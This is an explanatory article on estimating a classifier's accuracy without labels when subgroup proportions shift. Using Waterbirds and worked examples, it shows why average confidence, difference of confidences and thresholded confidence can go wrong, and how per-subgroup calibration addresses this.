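# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels when the mix of subgroups changes: why estimators fail, and which ones

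## What is label-free accuracy estimation, and what is a shift in the mix of subgroups?

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a classifier is right on data for which nobody has the right answers, or labels. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers measure its accuracy (the share of inputs it puts in the correct class) on examples whose class they already know. When the classifier is then used somewhere else, where the data differ, its accuracy may differ too. Someone could check by labeling a sample of the new data and counting the errors, but often nobody can do that in time, or at all.

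A label-free estimator predicts a classifier's accuracy on a new population without changing the classifier. It uses labelled source data, from the population on which the classifier's developers validated it, and unlabelled target data, from the population on which someone now wants to use it. This is the usual setup, and the one used in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator works for every possible change between source and target, so each one relies on some assumption about what has changed, whether or not its designers stated it.

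Label-free accuracy estimation is most obviously useful in hospitals. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging. A local hospital scans with its own protocol and may have no expert to annotate the images, so it cannot tell whether a model built elsewhere still works on them. In other settings, the labels arrive late. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, lists the delays for systems already in use. For Epic Systems' sepsis predictor, which uses electronic health records, a sepsis label takes days to weeks because it depends on coding or chart review.

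Using a model can make the true labels harder to obtain. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. When the drugs prevent an infection, the correct warning is recorded as a mistake, so the model appears less accurate the more infections it helps prevent. Labels are also lost when software reports "normal" chest X-rays by itself. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, hospitals can then no longer rely on the discrepancy audits they run on radiologists' reports, and one remedy is to have radiologists read a random selection anyway, which means paying for labels again. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their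 AI after implementation in 2024.

Teams without labels often monitor the inputs instead and raise an alarm when they drift. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, point out that this is a poor substitute for estimating performance, which may barely change even when the inputs change a lot. A drift measure also can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, and it doesn't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

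### Accuracy as a weighted average

One kind of change is simple enough to write down in full. Suppose the population consists of m subgroups, and that within each subgroup the distribution of inputs and labels never changes. Since the classifier does not change either, it has a fixed accuracy on each subgroup: a₁ on the first, a₂ on the second, and so on. Write s₁, s₂, … for the subgroups' shares of the source data and t₁, t₂, … for their shares of the target data, each set adding up to 1. Then

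source accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ

target accuracy = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₘaₘ

A mix shift is a move from the first line to the second, in which only the subgroups' shares change. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training distribution as a mixture of groups and the possible test distributions as all the other mixtures of the same groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, start from the same mixture and call the change "subpopulation shift". Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, add a restriction that the formula does not need, which is that each label keeps its overall share of the data.

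The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa and colleagues built for this purpose by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four subgroups. The training set is deliberately unbalanced, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Yang and colleagues give the sizes of the largest and smallest subgroups among the 4,795 training images, and the 95% figures determine the other two sizes to within about one image.

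| Subgroup | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | about 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network on these data in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst subgroup. Because their test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, they calculated the 97.3% with the formula, weighting the accuracy on each subgroup by its share of the training data.

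Those two figures can be used to estimate the effect of a mix shift. Suppose the worst group is waterbirds on land, as it is in *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of label-free estimators. This subgroup makes up 1.2% of the source, so accuracy on the other three must average about 97.7%. If waterbirds on land grow to a quarter of the data while the other subgroups keep their relative sizes, overall accuracy falls to 0.25 × 60.0 + 0.75 × 97.7, or about 88%. At half the data, it is about 79%. *ODP-Bench* uses a target that contains only waterbirds on land, so overall accuracy equals accuracy on that subgroup. In each case, overall accuracy falls because the mix changes, even though the network gets no worse on any subgroup.

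The gap between 97.3% and 60.0% comes from a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that does not hold in every subgroup. Chen and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so ordinary training may produce a classifier that relies on the ground. In Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues note that in sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, words like "never" appear so often in contradictions that a model can rely on them to predict contradiction, and then fail on contradictions without negation.

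### Neighbouring kinds of shift

The phrase "subpopulation shift" also covers a harder case, in which the target contains subgroups that the source lacks. For example, a classifier may be trained on images of only some breeds labelled "dog" and then tested on the others. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalization, and Garg and colleagues test their estimator on such "novel subpopulations", but novel-subgroup shift is a clearer name. Target accuracy is still the weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, but at least one subgroup has a source share of zero, so the source has no labelled examples from which to estimate its accuracy.

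Statisticians more often assume covariate shift or label shift, and the literature on estimators uses both assumptions. Write x for the input and y for its label. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays fixed. Garg and colleagues also require that every target input could occur in the source. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays fixed. The usual example is an epidemic, when there are more ill patients but they look much the same as ill patients did before.

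Is a mix shift a covariate shift? It depends on how much the input reveals. The probability of a label given an input is an average over the subgroups g from which the input might come:

P(y | x) = sum over g of P(g | x) × P(y | x, g)

The last factor is defined within a subgroup, so a mix shift doesn't change it. Only P(g | x), the probability that this input belongs to subgroup g, can change. If the input determines the subgroup, that probability is 1 for one subgroup and 0 for the rest, whatever the shares are. Then P(y | x) stays the same, and the mix shift is a covariate shift. This would be the case if the subgroups were just "photographs on land" and "photographs on water", each with its own blend of birds. The background is visible in the picture, so collecting more lake photographs would not change how any one of them should be labeled.

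The actual Waterbirds subgroups depend partly on the bird, which is the label. Suppose a blurred photograph of a bird in a forest is equally likely to turn up among waterbirds on land and among landbirds on land. In the training mix, the chance that it shows a waterbird is 56 out of 56 + 3,498, or 1.6%. In a target where the two subgroups are equally large, the chance is 50%. P(y | x) has changed for the same image, so the covariate shift assumption fails. P(y | x) doesn't change for a sharp photograph, because the bird, and so the subgroup, is clear from the image. How far a mix shift on Waterbirds departs from covariate shift therefore depends on how many images are ambiguous.

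The label shift assumption also fails there, because P(x | y) changes: when the fraction of waterbirds on land backgrounds rises from 5% to 50%, the typical waterbird picture is different. A mix shift reduces to label shift when each kind of bird keeps the same split of backgrounds and only the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds change. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses Waterbirds as an example in which both the association between bird and background and the proportion of each kind of bird change.

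Many shifts are none of these. Li and colleagues mainly study changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanning protocol. Such a change can alter the inputs within every subgroup, so that the accuracies a₁, a₂, … change too and their source values no longer hold.

### Confidence and calibration

Most label-free estimators start from the classifier's confidence. A neural network first computes a raw score z for each of its k classes, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

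pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Scores of 2 for waterbird and 0 for landbird give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the prediction is "waterbird" with confidence 0.88.

The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 0.88 confidence are right 88% of the time. A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) computes it by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores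 by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores above become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Li and colleagues describe a version that sets T so that average confidence on the labelled source data matches the accuracy there.

If a model is calibrated on a population, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so we can estimate that accuracy without labels by averaging the model's confidence. But calibration is a property of a model on a particular population. Białek and colleagues stress that it is an average over the whole distribution, so a model can be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated within particular groups.

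### How to score an estimator

Researchers test an estimator on target data that has labels. They withhold the labels from the estimator, then compare its estimate with the classifier's true accuracy. The most direct measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy across tests. An MAE of 5 means the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average.

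Many estimators produce no accuracy at all, only a score that ought to rise and fall with it, and for these an MAE makes no sense. Yu and colleagues therefore use Spearman's rank correlation. For each target dataset they take a set of n trained models, rank them once by score and once by true accuracy, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Some earlier papers report R-squared as well, the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for.

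Yu and colleagues show three ways R-squared can mislead, using models they scored on image collections. In the first case, R-squared was 0.912 but the rank correlation was only 0.475, because a few models with accuracies below 40% lay far from the rest and almost entirely determined the line. In the second, R-squared was 0.881 but the rank correlation was −0.911. The points lay close to a line that sloped the wrong way, so choosing models by their scores would have tended to pick the poorer ones. In the third, R-squared was only 0.475 because the scores followed a curve, although the rank correlation was fairly good, at 0.793.

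Rank correlation doesn't measure how far estimates are from the true accuracies, and this limitation matters more for mix shifts. If five models have true accuracies of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, and an estimator returns 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94%, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is perfect. R-squared is also 1 because the points lie exactly on a line, yet the MAE is 22 points. Estimates can also be close to the true accuracies but in the wrong order. For three models at 70, 71 and 72%, estimates of 72, 71 and 70% have a rank correlation of −1 and an MAE of 1.3 points.

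Whether an estimator's ranking errors or its errors in estimated accuracy matter more depends on the decision. Someone picking the best of thirty models for a new dataset can use an estimator that ranks them perfectly, even if its accuracy estimates are far too high. A hospital deciding whether its only model is accurate enough to use on next month's patients needs the estimate itself to be close to the true accuracy.

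## Why does average confidence give the wrong accuracy when the mix changes?

The simplest label-free estimator is average confidence, or AC. It takes the classifier's mean confidence on the target data as an estimate of its accuracy there. Write c(x) for the confidence of the prediction on input x. Then for n target inputs,

AC = (c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)) / n

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so AC is often too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed looking at how far confidence falls between source and target, and taking the same amount off the source accuracy. They call the fall the difference of confidences, or DoC:

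DoC = AC on source − AC on target

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − DoC

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on the source, and 88% mean confidence on the target. AC estimates the target accuracy as 88%. DoC subtracts the 7-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy and estimates 83%. From here on, "DoC" means this plain subtraction, which needs no training and which Guillory and colleagues call "DoC-Feat". They also fit a regression on artificially corrupted images to learn how many points of accuracy to subtract for each point of lost confidence.

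Both estimators are useful for many kinds of change. Guillory and colleagues tested them on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with targets that included sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an MAE of 23 points, compared with 9.2 for AC and 7.2 for DoC. In those tests, the target images looked different from the training images or were collected differently. But both estimators can be very inaccurate under a mix shift, which leaves the images within each subgroup unchanged.

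### When average confidence is correct

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that AC is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true target accuracy. Their main assumption is that the model is calibrated on the target data. Target accuracy is the average, over all confidence levels, of the fraction of predictions that are correct at each level. Under calibration, that fraction equals the confidence level, so the average is the mean confidence.

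AC is also consistent when the inputs are independent, because its variance is at most 1/(4n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. With 500 predictions, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points. If the model is also calibrated on the source, its accuracy there equals its average confidence there, so the two cancel in the DoC formula and DoC gives the same estimate as AC.

Developers can't check the calibration assumption on the target because it has no labels. They can check calibration on the source, but models calibrated there often don't stay calibrated under covariate shift (*Expectation Consistency Loss*, 2026). The usual remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that are more typical of the target.

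### The error on a new mix

Under a mix shift, we can calculate the exact error of any estimator that averages a score h(x) over the inputs. For AC, the score is the confidence. For DoC, it is the confidence minus a constant, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source. An estimator that uses the fraction of predictions above a confidence threshold also has this form, with a score of 1 for predictions above the threshold and 0 for the rest.

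Let h₁, h₂, … be the average scores in the subgroups. Because the inputs within each subgroup keep the same distribution, these averages are the same in source and target, just as the accuracies a₁, a₂, … are. The subgroup bias is the difference between the two:

b₁ = h₁ − a₁, b₂ = h₂ − a₂, and so on

The estimate on the target is t₁h₁ + … + tₘhₘ, and the true accuracy is t₁a₁ + … + tₘaₘ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

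target error = t₁b₁ + t₂b₂ + … + tₘbₘ

The error on the source is the same sum with the source shares in place of the target shares. If the estimator matches source accuracy, that sum is zero:

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₘbₘ = 0

Subtracting this zero from the target error gives the central result:

**target error = (t₁ − s₁)b₁ + (t₂ − s₂)b₂ + … + (tₘ − sₘ)bₘ**

The estimate's error is the sum of each subgroup's change in share times its bias. This formula holds for DoC with any model, because DoC's constant makes its estimate match accuracy on the source. It holds for AC when the model's mean confidence on the source equals its accuracy there.

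The error is zero for every possible mix exactly when every subgroup has zero bias. This condition is necessary because a target may contain only one subgroup, and the error is then that subgroup's bias. If all the biases are zero, their weighted sum is also zero, so the condition is sufficient. Calibration over the whole source guarantees only that the biases cancel when weighted by the source shares, and they generally stop cancelling once the shares change.

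With just two subgroups, A and B, the formula becomes

target error = (t_B − s_B) × (b_B − b_A)

so the error grows in proportion to the change in B's share. With three or more subgroups, the biases can also cancel on some mixes other than the source. A good estimate on one shifted test set is therefore weak evidence that the subgroup biases are small.

One of Kivimäki and colleagues' simulations shows the case in which every bias is zero, although they don't describe it in these terms. They drew confidence scores from a blend of three distributions, one producing mostly high scores, one middling and one low. They then randomly marked each prediction as correct with probability equal to its score, so each component is calibrated by construction. Changing the components' shares from 90, 8 and 2% to 80, 15 and 5% lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC's estimate fell with it, and its average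 error stayed close to zero at every step between the two mixes. If we treat the three components as subgroups, this is a mix shift, and AC remains accurate because there is no bias to reweight.

AC's error is the gap between confidence and accuracy on the target, and DoC's error is that gap minus the gap on the source. DoC therefore improves on AC whenever the two gaps have the same sign and the source gap is less than twice the size of the target gap. For example, if confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points on the source and by 8 on the target, AC is off by 8 points and DoC by only 2. This example shows that Kivimäki and colleagues are too strict when they state that DoC can do better only if an overconfident model becomes more overconfident on the target, or an underconfident one more underconfident.

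### A worked example

Suppose subgroup A makes up 90% of the source data and subgroup B the other 10%. The classifier is right on 95% of A with a mean confidence of 91%, and right on 50% of B with a mean confidence of 86%, so it is slightly underconfident on A and very overconfident on B. In the target data the shares are reversed, with A at 10% and B at 90%.

| | A only | B only | Source (90% A, 10% B) | Target (10% A, 90% B) |
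|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Mean confidence | 91% | 86% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −4 | +36 | 0 | +32 |

On the source, mean confidence and accuracy are both 90.5%, because the subgroups' gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel: 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 36 = 0. On the target, accuracy falls by 36 points, to 54.5%, but mean confidence falls by only 4, so AC gives 86.5%. DoC subtracts the 4-point fall from the source accuracy and gets the same estimate. Both estimates are 32 points too high, as the formula predicts: (0.1 − 0.9) × (−4) + (0.9 − 0.1) × 36 = 32.

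A stricter calibration test on the source might not have caught this. Matching the overall averages is a weak form of calibration, but a model that is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level can produce the same figures. For example, the classifier might use only two confidence levels, 96% and 76%, on 1,000 source examples.

| Confidence | From A | From B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
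| 96% | 666 correct of 675 | 30 correct of 50 | 696 of 725 = 96% |
| 76% | 189 correct of 225 | 20 correct of 50 | 209 of 275 = 76% |

The expected calibration error on this source is exactly zero, since accuracy equals confidence at each level. But a prediction at 96% confidence is right 98.7% of the time for inputs from A and 60% of the time for inputs from B. When the shares of A and B are reversed, most predictions at that level come from B, and accuracy there falls to about 66%. The model is no longer calibrated on the target, though its output for each input is unchanged. This happens even if the subgroup is obvious from the input, so that the shift is a covariate shift.

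More target data won't help either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Kivimäki and colleagues derive this interval for AC by treating each prediction as a coin toss that comes up correct with probability equal to its confidence. For 500 predictions on the reversed mix, the 95% interval is about 84% to 89%, while the true accuracy is 54.5%.

The example also shows how a large bias on a rare subgroup can go unnoticed. Since B is a ninth the size of A, 4 points of underconfidence on A cancel 36 points of overconfidence on B. The imbalance is greater on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images. If confidence exceeded accuracy by 40 points on that subgroup, underconfidence averaging about half a point on the other images would cancel it, and few people would worry about a calibration error that small.

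### Why small subgroups get high confidence

If the classifier were underconfident on B, the small subgroup, AC would be too low when B grew. The formula allows this, but there are good reasons to expect overconfidence on B, at least where the training data contain a spurious correlation.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on the training mix and still have very large subgroup biases. In the Waterbirds training images, 3,498 of the 3,554 pictures with land backgrounds (98.4%) show landbirds, and about 1,057 of the 1,241 with water backgrounds (85.2%) show waterbirds. Suppose a classifier sees only the background, and predicts "landbird" with 98.4% confidence on land and "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence on water. Its confidence matches its accuracy on each background, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

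| Subgroup | Confidence | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.4% | 100% | −1.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 85.2% | 100% | −14.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 85.2% | 0% | +85.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 98.4% | 0% | +98.4 |

If the four subgroups were equally common, this classifier would be 50% accurate, but AC would estimate 91.8%. The classifier's 98.4% confidence that a picture with land behind the bird shows a landbird is correct for the training mix, where 98.4% of such pictures do. Waterbirds on land get the same confidence because the classifier doesn't distinguish them from landbirds on land.

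The same arithmetic applies to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test whether a classifier can recognise blond hair. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 41% of the training photographs show men who are not blond and 1% show blond men. A classifier that recognised only sex could therefore predict "not blond" for every man with about 98% confidence. It would be calibrated over men as a whole but wrong on every blond man.

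Real networks use the bird as well as the background, which is why the network in the previous section still got 60% of its worst group right. But the background's influence on confidence shows up in another kind of experiment. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low, which normally raises accuracy on the remaining predictions. When there were spurious correlations, average accuracy did rise as the classifier declined more inputs, but accuracy on the worst group could fall. That can happen only if the confidence threshold removes a larger share of the worst group's correct predictions than of its wrong ones. This makes sense for a waterbird in a forest, because the background is evidence against the correct answer. The network may be only modestly confident when it correctly answers "waterbird",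 but it can be confidently wrong when it follows the background.

Fitting every training example does not remove these errors. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a model beyond the size needed to fit the training set can improve average test error and still worsen test error on minority groups. The paper's analysis of a linear model attributes this to a bias in training toward solutions that memorize fewer examples. A model that relies on the background fits nearly all of the Waterbirds training set and has to memorize only the exceptions. Memorizing the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land does little to help the model classify new ones. The training set also can't be used to measure the subgroup's bias, because the model may be both confident and correct on those 56 pictures.

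### Inflated scores in training

Imbalance can distort confidence even without a spurious feature. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses a linear classifier, which computes a raw score, or logit, as a weighted sum of the input's features. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The last layer of a neural network works the same way when there are two classes.

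Their model has two clouds of points, one for each class, with one class much rarer than the other. When there are many features relative to the number of training examples, a straight boundary can separate the training points perfectly, and the usual training methods tend toward the boundary with the largest margin. The margin is the distance, measured in score, between the boundary and the nearest training point. On new data, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, part of which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. On the training data, they follow the same distribution, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin, including those on the wrong side of the boundary, is exactly at the margin on the correct side.

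Lyu and colleagues prove that this distortion is greater for the rarer class. The classifier has a limited capacity to shift training points, and shifting those of the rare class uses less of it because there are fewer of them. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, the classifier pushed more than half of that class's training scores to the margin. They found the same pattern when they trained a final linear layer on real data: cell measurements with a rare class of 20%, photographs with one of 10%, and film reviews with one of 2%. Training scores are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will do on new members of a rare class.

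Lyu and colleagues also found in their simulations that calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, with predicted probabilities becoming more inflated. They had already moved the decision boundary to give the rare class a larger margin, which evens out the error rates of the two classes but did not prevent this inflation. They prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities rises with imbalance, but they do not prove the same for calibration error.

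This theory is about rare classes, so it may not fully carry over to subgroups. Waterbirds on land, for example, are a rare part of a class that is not especially rare. The theory's calibration measures also cover both classes together, so they don't give the bias within the rare one. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) cites earlier work for a parallel claim about subgroups, that a robust classifier needs a much larger margin on minority groups than on the majority. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu find overconfidence on subtypes absent from training in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), but they cite the theory only as a "candidate mechanism" for under-represented groups. That seems about right, since reliance on a spurious feature explains the overconfidence directly, and inflated training scores may add to it.

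### Why one temperature cannot fix it

Temperature scaling lowers every confidence if T is above 1 and raises them all if T is below 1, so it works well for a model that is overconfident everywhere. In the worked example, however, confidence has to rise by 4 points on A and fall by 36 on B, and no single T can do both. The usual fitting procedure gives T = 1, which changes nothing, because the model is already calibrated on the source.

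Suppose someone sets T = 2 anyway. If the example has two classes, the 96% confidence level becomes 83.0% and the 76% level becomes 64.0%. Mean confidence falls to 78.3% on A and 73.5% on B, so the biases are now −16.7 and +23.5 points. AC on the reversed mix falls to 74.0%, which is closer to the true 54.5%, but AC on the source is now 77.8%, well below the true 90.5%. Removing B's bias would require mean confidence on B to fall to 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. That would take an infinite temperature, which would also lower confidence on A to 50%.

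The change does not improve DoC's estimate. With two subgroups, DoC's error depends on the difference between their biases. Lowering both subgroups' confidence by similar amounts hardly affects that difference, which goes from 40 points to 40.2. DoC estimates 86.7% accuracy on the reversed mix, still 32 points too high.

Calibrating on the source can also make AC worse. Suppose the classifier in this example had started with the lower confidences. Raw AC would have been off by 19.5 points on the reversed mix. Calibration on the source would have restored the original confidences and raised the error to 32 points, because the general underconfidence had been offsetting part of the subgroup bias. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagree about whether calibration helps. They report that Guillory and colleagues found AC did better without temperature scaling, while Garg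 and colleagues found that calibration improved nearly all the estimators they tested. Those studies used many kinds of shift, so a hidden subgroup bias may not explain the disagreement. But when the mix shifts, there is no reason to expect that a better fit on the source always gives a better estimate on the target.

A more flexible adjustment has the same limitation if it uses only the confidence. For example, it could sort source predictions into bins by confidence and replace each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. In the example, this would leave the confidences of 96% and 76% unchanged. Two inputs with the same confidence always get the same adjusted confidence, even if such predictions are right 98.7% of the time in one input's subgroup and 60% of the time in the other's. To distinguish between them, the adjustment has to use something else about the input.

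### Calibration within each subgroup

Multiaccuracy is one of two stronger conditions that deal with subgroup bias directly. It requires the average prediction to be correct overall and within every subgroup on a chosen list. For a classifier's confidence, this means that mean confidence equals accuracy in each subgroup, so the biases b₁, b₂, … are all zero. AC is right on every mix exactly when this is true. If no subgroup's bias is larger than 2 points in either direction, AC's error is at most 2 points on any mix, because the error is a weighted average of the biases.

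Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it requires that, within every subgroup on the list, predictions made with confidence s are right a fraction s of the time, for every s. A multicalibrated model stays calibrated on every mix of those subgroups, because they all have the same accuracy at each confidence level, so their weights don't matter. It therefore satisfies Kivimäki and colleagues' assumption for any target that a mix shift can produce. Multiaccuracy is enough to estimate overall accuracy alone, but multicalibration matters when someone also wants to know the accuracy of, say, only the predictions made with more than 90% confidence.

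In the worked example, multiaccuracy is easy to achieve if the subgroup of each input is known. Adding 4 points to every confidence score in A and subtracting 36 from every score in B makes the average on the reversed mix 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5%, which is the true accuracy. The corrected scores don't have to be softmax probabilities, so they can go below 50%.

The correction is harder when subgroups depend on the label, as they do on Waterbirds. The target images have no labels, so the corrected score must be computed from the image alone, without knowing whether it belongs to "waterbirds on land" or "landbirds on land". For the background-only classifier, the score would have to average 0 on waterbirds on land and 1 on landbirds on land, which is impossible if the score is also computed only from the background. A score that uses the bird can do better, but it can't separate the subgroups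 where the pictures are ambiguous.

Either condition also needs enough source examples in every subgroup with both a class label and a subgroup label. The accuracy a measured on n examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a subgroup with 60% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points with 56 examples and 2 points with 600. If the subgroup is 1.2% of the source, finding 600 of its members would take about 51,000 randomly drawn source images. Multicalibration also divides each subgroup's examples among many confidence levels, so with ten bins, 56 examples average fewer than six per bin.

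The guarantee also covers only the subgroups on the list. A model may have zero bias on waterbirds on land as a whole because its overconfidence on gulls cancels its underconfidence on puffins. If gulls make up a larger share of the waterbirds on land in the target data, the two no longer cancel and the error returns. A longer list covers more such changes, but the number of subgroups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own labelled examples.

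## Does a confidence threshold do better than average confidence?

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, counts confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence. Garg and colleagues proposed it, and it needs neither subgroup labels nor any labels from the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out labelled source data and measure its accuracy there.
2. Give every prediction a score. The score can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, which is the sum of p × log p over the classes and is highest when one class has nearly all the probability.
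3. Find the threshold t for which the share of source predictions scoring above t equals the source accuracy.
4. Run the classifier on the target data. The share of predictions scoring above t is the estimated accuracy.

If a classifier gets 905 of 1,000 source examples right, the threshold t goes between the 905th and 906th highest scores. If 800 of 1,000 target predictions then score above t, the estimated target accuracy is 80%.

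ATC depends only on the order of the scores. With two classes, temperature scaling changes every confidence but keeps the order, so it has no effect on ATC. Using entropy instead of confidence makes no difference either. With more classes, temperature scaling and the switch to entropy can each reorder the predictions.

ATC did very well in Garg and colleagues' tests. On new photographs and sketches of the ImageNet objects, its MAE after temperature scaling was 0.8 points with the entropy score, compared with 6.0 for AC and 5.8 for DoC. The test closest to a mix shift used CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. Garg and colleagues made 18 target sets according to which demographic groups the comments mention. ATC's MAE there was 7.1 points, against 11.0 for both AC and DoC, which is proportionally a much smaller advantage than on ImageNet.

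### Subgroup bias with a threshold

The subgroup-bias formula from the previous section applies to ATC too. The predictions above t are either right or wrong, and the right predictions are either above t or below it. Subtracting accuracy from the share above t therefore leaves

subgroup bias = share wrong but above t − share right but below t

Garg and colleagues interpret their method in much the same way. The threshold makes these two kinds of mistake equally common on the source, and the estimate is correct if they are still equally common on the target. For the estimate to be correct on every possible mix, they must be equally common within each subgroup.

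In the two-subgroup example, suppose 93% of A and 68% of B lie above the threshold. On the source, where A is 90% of the data, ATC gives 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 68 = 90.5%, which matches the true accuracy. When the shares are reversed, ATC gives 0.1 × 93 + 0.9 × 68 = 70.5%, but the true accuracy is 54.5%. The estimate is 16 points too high because B is now 90% of the data, and ATC is 18 points too high on B, where accuracy is 50%, but only 2 points too low on A, where accuracy is 95%. AC was 32 points too high on the same mix, so the threshold halves the error here.

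But those percentages were only one possibility, because matching the source accuracy fixes only the weighted average of the shares of A and B above the threshold. If the classifier were confident enough on B for all of it to lie above the threshold, 89.4% of A would have to lie above it too, and ATC would estimate 98.9% accuracy on the reversed mix, which is much worse than AC's estimate. If exactly 95% of A and 50% of B were above the threshold, ATC's estimate would be exact.

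ATC does badly on the background-only classifier from the previous section. The classifier's accuracy on the Waterbirds training mix is 95.0%, but no threshold matches that figure exactly, because all the land pictures share one confidence and all the water pictures share a lower one. If tiny random differences break the ties, all the land pictures and 80.7% of the water pictures fall above the threshold. On an even mix of the four subgroups, ATC then estimates 90.3% and AC estimates 91.8%, while the true accuracy is 50%. For waterbirds on land alone, ATC estimates 100%, but the classifier is always wrong.

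### A case where ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple model in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly for every strength of the spurious correlation. The classes are +1 and −1, and there are two features. The reliable feature always has the same sign as the class, and its size r is spread evenly between two positive numbers, γ and c. The spurious feature is +1 or −1. It matches the class in more than half of the source examples, but can match it in any fraction of the target examples, from none to all. Inputs where it matches form the majority subgroup and the rest form the minority, so changing the strength of the correlation is a mix shift.

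The classifier is linear:

raw score = w₁ × reliable feature + w₂ × spurious feature

It predicts the class with the same sign as the score, and its confidence rises with the size of the score. The theorem requires w₁ to be positive, so the classifier must have learned something from the reliable feature. Ignoring the spurious feature would give perfect accuracy, but training on limited data usually gives that feature some weight too. Suppose w₂ is positive as well. Then the score in favour of the true class is

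- w₁r + w₂ in the majority
- w₁r − w₂ in the minority

and the prediction is right when this number is positive.

The majority's number is always positive, so all the errors are in the minority. The most confident error has a score of size w₂ − w₁γ, and the least confident majority prediction has a larger score, w₂ + w₁γ, so every error is less confident than every majority prediction. ATC's threshold is the point, rising from zero, at which as many source predictions lie below it as there are errors. The threshold reaches this point before it enters the majority's range, so every prediction below it belongs to the minority. Since all the errors belong to the minority too, the share of the minority below the threshold equals the minority's error rate. Both subgroup biases are therefore zero, and ATC is exact on every mix.

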